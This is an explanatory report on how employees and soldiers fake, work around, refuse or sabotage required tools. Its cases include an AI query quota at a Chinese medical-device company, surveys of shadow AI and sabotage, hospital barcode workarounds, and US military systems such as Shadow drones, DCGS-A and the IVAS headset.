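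In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) read employees' queries to an AI assistant to measure how much box-ticking a quota produced. On 1 March 2025, a large Chinese medical-device company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff the assistant, which was built on DeepSeek's language models. It could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

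Only 14.8% of employees tried the AI system in the first month. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, or about ten every working day. Employees who fell short received a formal warning the first time, and repeat offenders paid a 200-yuan fine, about 2% of average monthly pay.

By the end of April, 46% of employees had tried the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The order was probably the main reason for such a large jump straight after a month of low take-up, but it applied to every branch at once, so there is no comparison group. After three months, about four in ten employees still hadn't submitted a single query.

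Most of those who did use it stopped as soon as they met the quota. Among employees who submitted any queries in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity was low for the first half of the month and more than doubled in the last few working days.

Gong and colleagues used a language model to sort the queries, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers. They found that 31% of the queries either exactly repeated one the same person had made earlier that month or had nothing to do with work. The true share of pointless queries may be higher, since a reworded repeat counted as new and an employee may have asked a sensible question without reading the answer. But more than two-thirds of the queries looked like real work, and the company had been getting far fewer of those without the quota.

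Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, so in July headquarters halved the quota without looking at what staff were typing. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as an order and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, eight switched later, and 15 kept enforcing the old quota until at least December. The researchers could therefore compare branches with different quotas in the same month.

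The lower quota cut usage by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or about 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of those. Work-related queries fell by only 2.7, which could easily be chance, although the 95% confidence interval extends to a fall of about 12. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5. Halving the quota therefore probably removed very little real use. Even employees who had tried the assistant before any order to use it submitted fewer junk queries under the lower quota.

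Sales rose by 7% when a branch switched (confidence interval roughly 1% to 14%). Gong and colleagues had individual sales figures for only some 500 salespeople in eight branches, but the result didn't depend on any one branch. The increase is surprisingly large, because 26 junk queries at two minutes each take less than an hour a month, which is unlikely to reduce anyone's sales by 7%. The researchers suggest that salespeople may also have used the assistant better, or that the rush to meet the quota at the end of the month had been crowding out their normal work. Their data can't separate these explanations.

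The employees who did better still had to submit 100 queries, so the study is evidence against a quota of 200 but not against mandates in general. It also can't show whether sales would have been higher or lower without a quota.

### How many workers pretend to use AI

Most employers don't read their employees' queries, so estimates of faked use in other companies come from surveys. The best-known figure is from Howdy, a company that recruits technology workers, which surveyed 1,047 full-time professionals in June 2025 (Macao News, *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI*). In the survey, 16% of US workers said they sometimes pretended to use AI (HR Dive; Shein 2025, *AI at Work*), and 22% felt compelled to use it in situations where they weren't confident about it (Shein 2025). About half said their employer officially expected them to use AI, and another quarter said the expectation was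 unofficial (Macao News).

The 16% includes both people who pretended once in a meeting and people who pretend every day, so it doesn't measure how much AI use is fake. People who fake use at work may also not admit it in a survey. The 16% can't be compared with the medical-device company's 31%, which is a share of queries rather than people.

Several other surveys measure behavior that can be mistaken for faked use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, covers a survey by the software company WalkMe that measured faked knowledge. The share of workers who had pretended in meetings to know about AI fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 3,750 people in 14 countries in which 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. Someone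 who does one task by hand in a month may still use AI heavily and well. Another report in Fortune (2026) covers a survey by the AI company Writer in which 29% of workers admitted to sabotage, which is also different from faked use.

Workers also hide AI use, so recorded use can be too low as well as too high. Fortune (2025) reported that 28.4% of Gen Z workers exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5% played it down to others, while 62.6% had passed off work done with AI as entirely their own.

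Employees may have good reason to hide their use of AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used it and 24% of those who had. Supervisors trusted AI users less even in workplaces that encouraged AI use. If a manager counts an employee's queries but distrusts work done with AI, the employee does best to run up queries on the company's tool and hide any real help she gets from AI.

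Employers also can't count much of the real use. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 70% of employees used free public AI tools and only 42% used tools their employer provided.

Managers' own records can also mislead them. Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Embrace AI But Find Adoption Bottleneck Is More Organizational* quotes a Cisco executive as saying that employees who get promoted use AI about 50% more often than others. Ambitious people may do more of everything managers notice. And if a company promotes people for using AI, its promoted staff will use more AI even if the tool is worthless.

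### Clear strategies and burnout

Staff may respond better if they understand what the AI is for. The largest body of evidence on this is from the Gallup Workforce Panel, which surveyed more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found that the share who used AI at work several times a week rose from under 10% to over 27% in that period. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI that often than similar employees who didn't.

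The link between frequent AI use and feelings about work depended on whether employees saw a clear strategy. Among those who didn't, frequent users scored 0.115 standard deviations higher on burnout than employees who seldom or never used AI. This gap is small, since a randomly chosen frequent user would be more burnt out than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 53% of the time. Among people who had changed jobs, the gap was 0.272 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 58%.

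Makridis writes that a clear strategy tends to reverse the link between frequent AI use and burnout, but the published estimates show the link only shrinking. A clear strategy reduces the burnout gap by 0.074 in the full sample and 0.234 among job changers, and in both cases frequent users remain slightly more burnt out than others. Frequent users were also about 0.2 standard deviations more engaged than others, meaning they felt more involved in their work, when there was a clear strategy, and about as engaged as others when there wasn't.

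None of this shows that announcing a strategy would make staff use AI more or protect them from burnout. Someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have noticed that a strategy exists. Employers are also more likely to have a strategy if AI is useful in their work, as in technology companies, and their staff would use it anyway. People with too much work may turn to AI because they are already exhausted.

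Makridis dealt with some of these problems by comparing the same people at different times, which removes the influence of anything permanent about them. The link between clear strategy and engagement then became much weaker, at 0.064 standard deviations for frequent users, but didn't disappear. This method can't rule out other changes that affect both AI use and engagement. An employee who gets a better manager, for example, may hear more about AI, use it more and enjoy work more. People who change jobs get a new manager, new colleagues and often new pay along with the new AI strategy.

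A clear strategy may mostly be a sign of good management. Employees were more likely to report one if they received useful feedback and trusted their leaders. Makridis suggests that they judge whether a strategy exists by how their managers behave rather than by official announcements. The question also doesn't distinguish between orders and encouragement. A company can have a clear strategy of letting staff decide, so the panel can't show whether mandates work.

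### Short trials and standing quotas

The two Chinese companies offer better evidence about mandates, and their results are compatible because they ordered different things.

| | Education company, 2019 | Medical-device company, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff had to do | Let the algorithm choose the teacher for every booking | Submit 200 queries a month, later 100 in 27 of 42 branches |
| Duration | Three weeks | At least nine months |
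| Enforcement | The booking screen offered no other option | A warning, then a fine |
| Could staff comply without really using the tool? | No | Yes |
| Effect on real use | Up by 15.8 percentage points after the order ended | Many first-time users, but about a third of queries were junk |
| Effect on results | No detectable change in sales, less effort | Sales rose by 7% when the quota fell |

The education company required staff to use the algorithm for a task they had to do anyway, so each booking served a real customer. The medical-device company set everyone the same quota of queries, regardless of how many questions their work raised, so an employee with three useful questions a day had to make up another seven.

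Staff at the education company also had to use the algorithm on their best leads, and within 17 days they knew whether each lead had bought. This gave them a fairer, though noisy, impression of what the algorithm could do. The assistant's users could see whether an answer was helpful, but the only information the interface showed about the mandate was how many queries they had submitted that month. For someone trying to reach 200, another query helps just as much whether or not she reads the reply.

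When the trial ended and the education company's staff were free to choose again, their use of the algorithm showed what they thought of it. They still booked about 63% of leads by hand, so the company could see that they were only partly persuaded. A company can't see this while a quota is in force, but the medical-device company could have learned as much by suspending its quota for a month.

The comparison is limited because the education company's algorithm did one narrow job, while the assistant answered questions on any subject. The assistant might therefore have been harder to introduce, whether or not people were ordered to use it. The algorithm also turned out to be about as good as the education company's staff. People who use a bad tool for three weeks should learn to avoid it. That is useful for the employer to know, but those three weeks could be dangerous for patients if the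 tool were a medical one.

A hospital could lower that danger by ordering nurses to read every patient's deterioration score for a month while leaving them free to decide whether to call a doctor. It would be harder to give nurses the kind of feedback the sales staff got. Sales staff in the required group made about 70 bookings each in three weeks, and each booking either ended in a purchase or didn't. A nurse might see only one or two patients collapse in a month. When she responds to a true alarm in time, the patient may never collapse, and the alarm then looks false to her. The hospital would also have to show her the results from many wards.

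## Workarounds, unapproved tools and sabotage

Besides faking their use of a required system, employees who dislike it can refuse it openly, work around it, use a tool of their own, obey the order so literally that it causes trouble, or try to make the system fail. Managers and journalists often call all of these sabotage. A manager who does so may punish an employee who was only trying to get the work done, and fail to fix the fault that made them improvise.

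### Intent, concealment and effect

These responses differ in what the employee wants, whether she hides what she is doing, and how it affects the work.

| | What the employee wants | Does she hide it? | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | To avoid the system or change the order | No | The system does no good, but managers know that |
| Workaround | To finish the job despite the system | Sometimes | The job gets done, often without a safety check |
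| Shadow AI | To do the job with a tool she prefers | Usually | The work may improve, but nobody supervises the tool |
| Literal obedience | To show that the order is a bad one | No, she wants managers to notice | Delay and wasted effort |
| Sabotage | To make the system fail or look bad | Almost always | Poor results that managers blame on the system |

On the hospital ward, a nurse who refuses openly tells her manager that she won't use the deterioration score until she has seen how accurate it is. A nurse who obeys literally calls a doctor for every patient who scores above 70, including a dying man whose doctors have agreed to give him only comfort care. She records each call so that management can see how many were pointless, which exposes a real fault in the order. A saboteur could cause just as many pointless calls by typing in false pulse rates, but that would make the score look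 worse than it is. Literal obedience can still hurt patients, because pointless calls take doctors away from patients who need them.

The same act can be a workaround or sabotage, depending on the user's reasons. Suppose a caseworker pastes a family's file into a public chatbot that her employer hasn't approved. If she does it because the approved assistant keeps crashing and her report is due at five, she is using shadow AI as a workaround. If she hopes that a leak will embarrass the managers who brought in AI, it is sabotage. The family's privacy suffers equally in both cases, and an investigator will find the same upload in the network records. But the employer needs a better assistant in the first case and a disciplinary hearing in the second.

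### Barcodes, antennas and risk scores

Researchers have documented these behaviours most thoroughly with technology older and simpler than modern AI. Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, so that a computer can check both against the prescription. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround by shadowing nurses, interviewing staff and analysing records of overrides at five hospitals. Some staff stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes to carts, scanners or doorframes, or kept them on a ring on their belts. Others scanned medicines in advance and carried several patients' doses on one cart.

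Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes of workarounds to barcode checks, including smudged labels, dead batteries, weak wireless signals, emergencies, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Even a nurse who fully supported the checks would have run into all of these problems.

Nurses overrode the barcode system's alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded. That figure misses many workarounds, because a copy of a patient's barcode stuck to a doorframe scans the same way as the one on the patient's wristband. Scanning the copy confirms that the medicine is meant for that patient, but not that the patient is the person in the bed.

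Los Angeles police officers appear to have gone further and disabled equipment that recorded them. Their patrol cars picked up sound from transmitters on the officers' belts. In 2013 inspectors found that about half of some 80 cars in one division were missing antennas that helped receive the signal, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2014. At least ten cars in nearby divisions were missing them too. Nobody established a motive, but with dozens of antennas gone, an innocent one seems unlikely. The police chief chose not to look for the culprits, because many officers shared each car. Instead, the department made officers confirm at the start and end of every shift that the antennas were in place.

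Christin (2017), in *Algorithms in practice*, observed staff in US criminal courts resisting software that rates the risk a defendant poses. They dragged their feet, gamed the tools or criticised them openly. Some judges and prosecutors gave the scores little attention, and some of the staff who entered the data adjusted it to get the score they thought was right. Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared a court with a large urban police department and found foot-dragging and obscured data in both. Both groups feared that the tools would devalue their skills and help managers watch them.

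Both studies relied on observation and interviews, so they can't show how common such behaviour was. But they do show that a tool can appear to be in full use while having little influence. If a staff member adjusts the answers until the score matches her own opinion, the file will contain a risk score that looks like independent evidence.

### Resistance to AI tools in 2025 and 2026

Open refusal can be very common among people who expect AI to replace them. The Korean news article *일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요* (이, 2026) cites a survey of 169 union members at the call centre of South Korea's National Health Insurance Service. Of these, 78.1% said they tended to refuse the company's demands to use AI, and 88.8% thought AI would eliminate their jobs. Union members may be more willing than other staff to refuse, and to admit it.

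Many workers also use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as shadow AI. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that two-thirds of workers have done so. In June 2025 NHS England warned hospitals and family doctors about unapproved AI software that transcribes conversations with patients. Front-line clinicians had started using it to reduce their paperwork before the health service had checked it.

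There is much less evidence of deliberate damage. A retail data analyst quoted in Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* said outright sabotage was rare. He had more often seen teams underuse AI features, go back to manual methods or ignore recommendations without a clear reason. Even the Chinese employees who submitted junk queries were trying to meet a quota, though this inflated the usage figures and made the assistant look more popular than it was.

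Estimates of sabotage depend heavily on the definition. According to 이, the research company Gartner described three types of "AI sabotage" in a report in late November 2026. In the first, employees pretend to support AI, feign clumsiness with it and carry on as before. The second is shadow AI. In the third, employees distort their instructions to the AI or leave out data to make its output worse. Only the third clearly fits the narrower meaning of sabotage, although feigned clumsiness could also fit if employees aim to make the tool look unusable.

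### The claim that 29% of employees sabotage AI

The most quoted figure on resistance to AI comes from Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. Writer (2026) reported that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z (people born from about 1997), admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in December 2025 and January 2026. They included only executives whose companies permitted generative AI and employees who already used it at work. The figure therefore leaves out workers who didn't use AI, including any who had refused it completely.

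Writer's examples of sabotage were entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds skipping AI training and ignoring company guidelines. People do these things for many reasons besides wanting AI to fail. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) also mentions employees who deliberately produced poor work to make AI look less effective, which is clearly sabotage. Writer's announcement doesn't give the share of employees who did this.

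In the previous year's survey, Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), 31% of 800 US employees said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The most common act was entering company information into an unapproved AI tool, at 27%. The survey also found that 20% used tools their employer didn't permit, and 16% had not reported an AI security leak they knew about.

If these are shares of all employees, and the 31% consists of everyone who admitted to at least one act, then 87% of the employees counted as saboteurs admitted to putting company information into an unapproved tool. Only 4% of all employees would have admitted solely to other acts on the list. The headline figure would then mostly measure shadow AI.

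The report separately states that one in ten workers were tampering with performance metrics to make AI seem to underperform, deliberately producing poor output, refusing to use AI, or refusing training. The wording doesn't make clear whether one in ten did each of these or any of them. If it means any, fewer than 10% may have done deliberate damage by tampering with metrics or producing poor work, since the figure includes people who only refused. If it means each, between 10% and 20% did deliberate damage, depending on how many did both.

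| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Employees surveyed | 800 in the US | 1,200 in the US and Europe |
| Admitted to sabotage | 31% | 29% |
| Younger employees who did | 41% | 44% |
| Put company information into outside tools | 27%, into unapproved tools | 35%, into public tools |
| Main examples in the announcement | Refusing AI tools or their output | Entering data into public tools, using unapproved tools, refusing AI |

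The 35% comes from Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), and it is hard to reconcile with the 29%. Writer lists putting proprietary information into a public tool as an example of sabotage, yet at least 6% of employees must have done this without being counted as saboteurs. Perhaps the sabotage question asked about motives as well as actions. If so, the 29% would be closer to a count of real saboteurs than the previous year's 31%, and the two sabotage figures would measure different things.

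The fall from 31% to 29% is small enough to be chance, and the two surveys covered different countries. The figures for younger employees aren't comparable either. Writer's 2025 report gives the 41% figure for Millennials and Gen Z together in one place and for Gen Z alone in another. The combined group is almost certainly correct, because Workplace Insight gives 23% for older employees, and the two groups average 31% only if the younger one makes up about 44% of the sample. Gen Z alone is unlikely to have made up that much, since it was just 20% of the 2026 sample, according to Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026). EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* nevertheless presents the change from 41% to 44% as a rise among Gen Z.

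TechRepublic changed the meaning further when it reported that 31% of employees admitted to refusing to use AI tools or outputs. Refusal was among the behaviours that one in ten employees admitted to. The mistake is understandable, because Writer's own announcement on Business Wire gave refusal as its only example.

Writer also has a commercial interest in how people interpret the survey. It sells a platform that lets IT departments control how staff use AI, and it ends its account of the 2026 results by recommending that kind of control and its own product. The company gains if its customers regard an employee's use of a rival's chatbot as sabotage, though that doesn't make the employees' answers false.

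### Why people resist

Angelo reports that 30% of employees who admitted to sabotage in 2026 said they didn't want AI to take their job. This was the most common reason, followed by security risks (28%), AI diminishing their value or creativity (26%) and a badly executed company strategy (26%). ITPro adds that 20% complained of extra work.

The fear isn't unreasonable, even where employers aren't cutting jobs. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the investment firm Apollo on 321 US occupations. After 2023, real wage growth slowed by 6.7 percentage points in the occupations that used AI most, relative to less exposed ones, with no significant effect on employment. The slowdown was greatest among the lowest-paid. But Apollo measured exposure only by the use of one company's AI, and other researchers have found little sign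 of lower wages across the economy.

Job fear explains refusal better than it explains shadow AI. In Writer's 2025 survey, 35% of employees were paying for AI tools themselves because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted. Some may have been trying to look productive to keep their jobs, but they weren't trying to keep AI out of their work. In the same survey, 28% of the self-described saboteurs called their company's tools low-quality. Charles Radclyffe, a software entrepreneur, told ITPro that shadow AI often arises because the approved tools aren't very good. If he is right, better software would reduce shadow AI more than stricter penalties would.

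Security concerns seem an odd motive for sabotage in 2025, because most of the saboteurs had probably put company data into unapproved tools themselves. The group may have included both cautious people who refused AI for fear of leaks and less cautious people who caused leaks, in which case an average of their motives would describe neither.

Surveillance worries some staff even when the AI helps them. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, reports a warning from the AI company Anthropic that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, cites an analysis of employer reviews on Glassdoor. Of the criticisms of AI, 20% concerned replacement, 14% concerned forced use of AI tools, and 10% concerned the use of AI for surveillance or for communicating with workers. People with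 strong opinions are more likely to write reviews, so these figures show the range of complaints better than they show how many workers share them.

Concern for their professional standing can lead people to reject a required AI system or hide their use of AI. An experienced insurance claims assessor may see the system as a sign that her skill is no longer valued much. Yet if she uses AI well, colleagues may think less of her. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 US workers, reported in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, people were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even when the work was identical. The assessor might therefore refuse the company's tool in public and use another in private, even if she has no objection to AI.

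### A labour dispute or a failure to adapt

Merchant argues that how people feel about AI at work depends on how much power they have there. In the Glassdoor reviews, people at director level or above were the most positive, while 98% of insurance claims adjusters' comments about AI were negative. Managers can usually choose when to use AI, and an error in a memo is unlikely to get them fired. Staff who are ordered to use it often can't choose, but they must still answer for mistakes in the work. On this view, resistance is a dispute over jobs, pay and control, and employers should settle it by negotiating.

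According to 이, the South Korean metalworkers' union and the employers' association signed an agreement on 27 November 2026 that covers AI in production and personnel management. Employers must notify the union in advance. If the union asks, the two sides must review the effects and agree on measures to protect jobs, training, safety and personal data before the AI comes into use. This gives workers a way to object without hiding or damaging anything.

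People who see resistance as a failure to adapt usually blame employers for poor preparation, and sometimes blame the workers. Smith (2026), in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, quotes the consultant Aram Arslanian, who says companies rush into training before staff are ready. He thinks most employees follow their colleagues, but that the few who cause chaos probably shouldn't be in the organisation. IgniteTech took an extreme version of this approach when it replaced about 80% of its staff. Stoller (2026), in *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*, attributes the dismissals to resistance to AI.

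Some evidence supports this view. Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,986 employees and found that 37% didn't use AI, although they could have, because their co-workers weren't using it. These people had no evident quarrel with their employer. Smith cites a Canadian report in which only 37% of workers said their employer had given them adequate AI training. Training and a few enthusiastic colleagues might well be enough to get many non-users to use AI.

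Writer and Workplace Intelligence also point out that heavy AI users were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a pay rise in the past year. That is weaker evidence that the slow adopters were wrong about AI, because 77% of executives in the same survey said they wouldn't consider promoting employees who refused to become proficient in it.

Many workers who fear AI already know that it is useful. In a survey of 1,078 South Korean games workers cited by 이, 80.3% said AI had made them more efficient and 77.3% felt less secure in their jobs because of it, so at least 57.6% said both. More training won't reassure these workers, because a tool that works better gives them more reason to fear for their jobs.

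In Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026), Jamie MacLennan of Telus Health, a workplace health provider, blames sabotage on companies' poor explanations of their AI strategy. Better explanations help if workers fear cuts that nobody intends to make. But in Writer's 2026 survey, 69% of executives said their company was making layoffs because of AI, and 60% planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use it. Only 27% of employees thought they could lose their job for refusing, according to EMARKETER. In companies making or planning such layoffs, an honest explanation might well increase resistance. The labour-dispute view therefore fits better where management plans to cut jobs, though neither view helps much if people avoid a tool because it doesn't work.

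A worker has little to gain from resisting alone. If AI lowers pay across an occupation, her refusal won't raise it, and she may miss out on a promotion. Lichtenberg cites a survey of 1,005 US workers by the company Software Finder in which those who resisted AI earned about 20% less than those who embraced it. Much of that gap probably exists because managers and other well-paid staff take up AI more readily. Still, she has an incentive to resist secretly, unless a union can resist openly on her behalf.

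### The hazards of hidden use

Hidden use of AI creates risks that open refusal doesn't, most obviously data leaks. When a caseworker pastes a family's file into a public chatbot, the text goes to a company that may have no contract with her employer. That company may store the text or use it to train later models, depending on the account and its settings. Her employer may be unable to have the file deleted, and can't warn the family if it doesn't know about the upload.

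In March 2025 a contractor working for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows about a housing programme for flood victims. It contained names, addresses, contact details and some health information. The authority told the public in October that up to 3,000 people might be affected and that it had no evidence that anyone had published the data. The contractor was probably only trying to deal with a large spreadsheet.

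It is hard to know how often such leaks happen. In Writer's 2026 survey, 67% of executives believed that an unapproved AI tool had caused a leak or security breach at their company, but Writer didn't check whether they were right. Penalties can also keep leaks hidden. In its 2025 report, Writer treats the 16% of employees who hadn't reported a leak as retaliating against their employer. Fear is a simpler explanation for many of them, since reporting their own leak would also mean admitting they had used a forbidden tool.

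Unapproved tools also escape the checks that employers make on approved ones. If a hospital finds that its official assistant sometimes confuses two similar drug names, it can warn staff and review the affected notes. It can't do that for a chatbot on a nurse's phone. Hidden use can distort evaluations too. Suppose the hospital compares a ward that has the official assistant with one that supposedly has no AI, but half the nurses on the second ward secretly use a chatbot. The official assistant may then seem to make no difference, even if both tools save a lot of time.

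Finally, the records may misstate how staff did their work. In Australia, the Victorian Information Commissioner investigated a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a court report. The investigation, published in 2024, concerned a much older model than those in use now. Someone had told child protection staff that the child's father used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report mentioned the doll as a sign that the parents provided suitable toys. The error didn't change the outcome of the case, but a reader would have taken the passage for the judgment of a professional who knew the family. The commissioner also found that nearly 900 of the department's employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, when the department had no specific rules on using such tools.

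False records can also mislead people who build or assess the next system. If nurses type in their observations at the end of the round, as in the workaround on the hospital ward, the records will show that patients deteriorated later than they did. A developer who trains a new score on those records may teach it to raise the alarm too late, and she may not notice because she would test it against the same wrong times.

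## Military systems that troops left unused

Armed forces have more power than civilian employers to make people use a system. A soldier can't resign because she dislikes her equipment, and US military law makes disobeying a lawful order a crime. But orders alone don't ensure real use. Troops have left required systems at base, disconnected them or asked for something else.

Soldiers also have little say in the equipment they get. Officials choose most of it years before troops receive it, and they answer more for budgets and schedules than for how it performs in the field. Plummer (2025), a former Pentagon official, writes in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that a US military AI programme can pass most of its major reviews without meaningful input from the people who will operate it.

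An officer who reports that a system is failing may damage her career, because the superiors who decide on her promotion may have backed the system. Even a mild reluctance to pass on bad news can hide a failure. Suppose 40 companies complain that a system is useless, and battalion, brigade and division staffs each pass on half of the complaints they receive. Army headquarters would hear from only five companies, and might assume the other 35 were satisfied.

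### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

The US Army spent more than a decade pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, but some units stopped using the drones in combat. The Shadow was a surveillance aircraft that soldiers controlled from the ground, and it didn't use modern AI. Steckler (2026) describes the programme in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, partly from experience as an army aviation officer in a squadron that used the pairing.

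The idea came from Iraq, where in 2006 an aviation brigade successfully teamed Apache helicopters with drones from a unit called Task Force ODIN. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said that 80% of missions succeeded when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked together. If his figures are right, teaming prevented up to three-quarters of the failures, though the two sets of missions may not have been alike. The task force chose its aircraft to suit each mission. Some of its drones carried weapons, some kept constant watch and some relayed radio messages, and the unit kept changing their hardware and software.

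The army had a different reason for putting Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command from 2014. It was retiring its scout helicopter, the OH-58, and needed something else to do the scouting. It chose the Shadow because aviators knew it and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. The drone now supported the helicopter by looking ahead and marking targets while the Apache stayed behind cover.

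The Shadow drone worked poorly alongside Apache helicopters. It took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle, so it often couldn't keep up. The cockpit controls didn't work smoothly, and Apache crews, who were already busy, had to look away from their own sensors and deal with technical faults to use the drone. Infantry units had liked the same aircraft when it only watched the ground for them. Jim Lollar, who operated Shadows, told Steckler that the infantry considered the drone a valued asset, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

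Some units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed. One company commander explained that they already had more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft in the country. This was sensible, and it doesn't count as disuse because the Shadow would not have helped them. But the programme continued. In 2021 the army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would end, the army was still publishing papers that praised it. The pairing lasted until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

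Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who persist and report success, and the lack of any channel for junior leaders to raise concerns. His account relies on his own service and a small number of interviews, and he doesn't say how many units left their drones behind. But he has no obvious reason to belittle a programme that won his own squadron an award. The army may also have kept the pairing because it had no other replacement for the scout helicopter. It was developing a new one but cancelled the project in February 2024.

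### The intelligence system that units asked to replace

Intelligence units in Afghanistan were more open about what they wanted. The army had built the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) to combine drone video, informants' reports, intercepted calls and other intelligence in one searchable network. It was conventional software, and many analysts found it slow and hard to use.

In July 2010 Michael Flynn, then the senior US military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for better analytical software, writing that lives were being lost without it. Several army units then asked for a commercial product made by Palantir. Headquarters delayed or turned down some of these requests, saying the army's own system, DCGS-A, already did the job. In 2012 army testers found that DCGS-A's servers failed and needed a restart about every five and a half hours.

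Palantir's software spread quickly where troops could get it. The marine officer Drew Cukor recalls that it gained 250 users within eight weeks of its introduction in Afghanistan in 2011 (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of military AI). By combining records from different sources, it once showed that US forces had raided the same place at least 20 times. Cukor helped bring in the software, so he isn't a neutral witness, but analysts facing a deadline had little reason to use a second system unless it helped them.

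Army officials had a reasonable defence of DCGS-A, which connected to many more sources than Palantir's product and did many more jobs. They also feared that a commercial system would trap the army's data in a format that other systems couldn't read. Headquarters judged DCGS-A by everything it connected, but analysts cared about the one job they did every day. Both views could be right, but additional sources are of little use to an analyst who can't find anything in them.

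These units asked openly for the tool they wanted, unlike office workers who use shadow AI, but getting a result took years. Palantir sued in 2016, and a federal judge ruled that the army had broken the law by not properly considering commercial products. In 2019 the army chose Palantir to replace part of DCGS-A.

### The headset that did worse than existing equipment

IVAS, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, is a headset that displays maps, thermal images and the positions of other troops over a soldier's view. Microsoft based it on its HoloLens goggles, and AI was only a small part of it. Soldiers tried this system before the army bought it in bulk, so their objections came out earlier.

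The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials treated user acceptance as a core measure of progress. They surveyed soldiers after trials and used the answers to change the headset. But they never decided how much acceptance was enough, so no survey result could count as a failure. According to Janes, army policy didn't require them to set a minimum. The inspector general warned that the army could waste up to $21.88 billion, the most the programme might cost, on a system that soldiers might not want to use or might not use as intended. The army called the claim "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army’s futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*.

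A trial the same year supported the soldiers. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, reported that an infantry company completed its missions more successfully with its existing equipment than with the first version of IVAS. On a live-fire range, soldiers wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. They had used their old equipment for much longer, so some of the difference may have come from lack of practice with the headset. But the headset's low-light sensors, display and field of vision also showed no improvement since earlier tests.

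The army ordered a redesign, and in 2025 Anduril, a defence technology company, took over the work from Microsoft. The programme was expensive and late, but the army did not spend anywhere near $21.88 billion on headsets that soldiers would not have used.

### American drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have been quicker to drop equipment that fails. Early in the war with Russia, many of their soldiers criticised the drones the United States sent. Steckler gives the example of the Switchblade, a small aircraft that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. Its makers hadn't tested it enough against electronic warfare, and it performed poorly once Russian forces began jamming the signals drones need for navigation and control.

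In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that small drones from US start-ups had mostly disappointed in Ukraine because they were expensive, prone to faults and hard to repair. Some couldn't fly as far or carry as much as their makers had advertised. Ukrainian units turned to cheap drones they could assemble from Chinese parts and modify themselves. Most of the drones on both sides had a human pilot and little autonomy, so the soldiers were rejecting particular machines rather than AI.

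Price mattered as much as jamming. According to Steckler, a Switchblade costs about $100,000, while most of the expendable drones that Ukraine uses cost less than $1,000. A unit could therefore have at least 100 cheap drones for the price of one Switchblade. Even if only one in ten reached its target, that would be ten hits instead of at most one. The cheap drones need many more pilot hours, and Ukraine trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025. But an army that flies about 9,000 drones a day can't rely on a $100,000 model.

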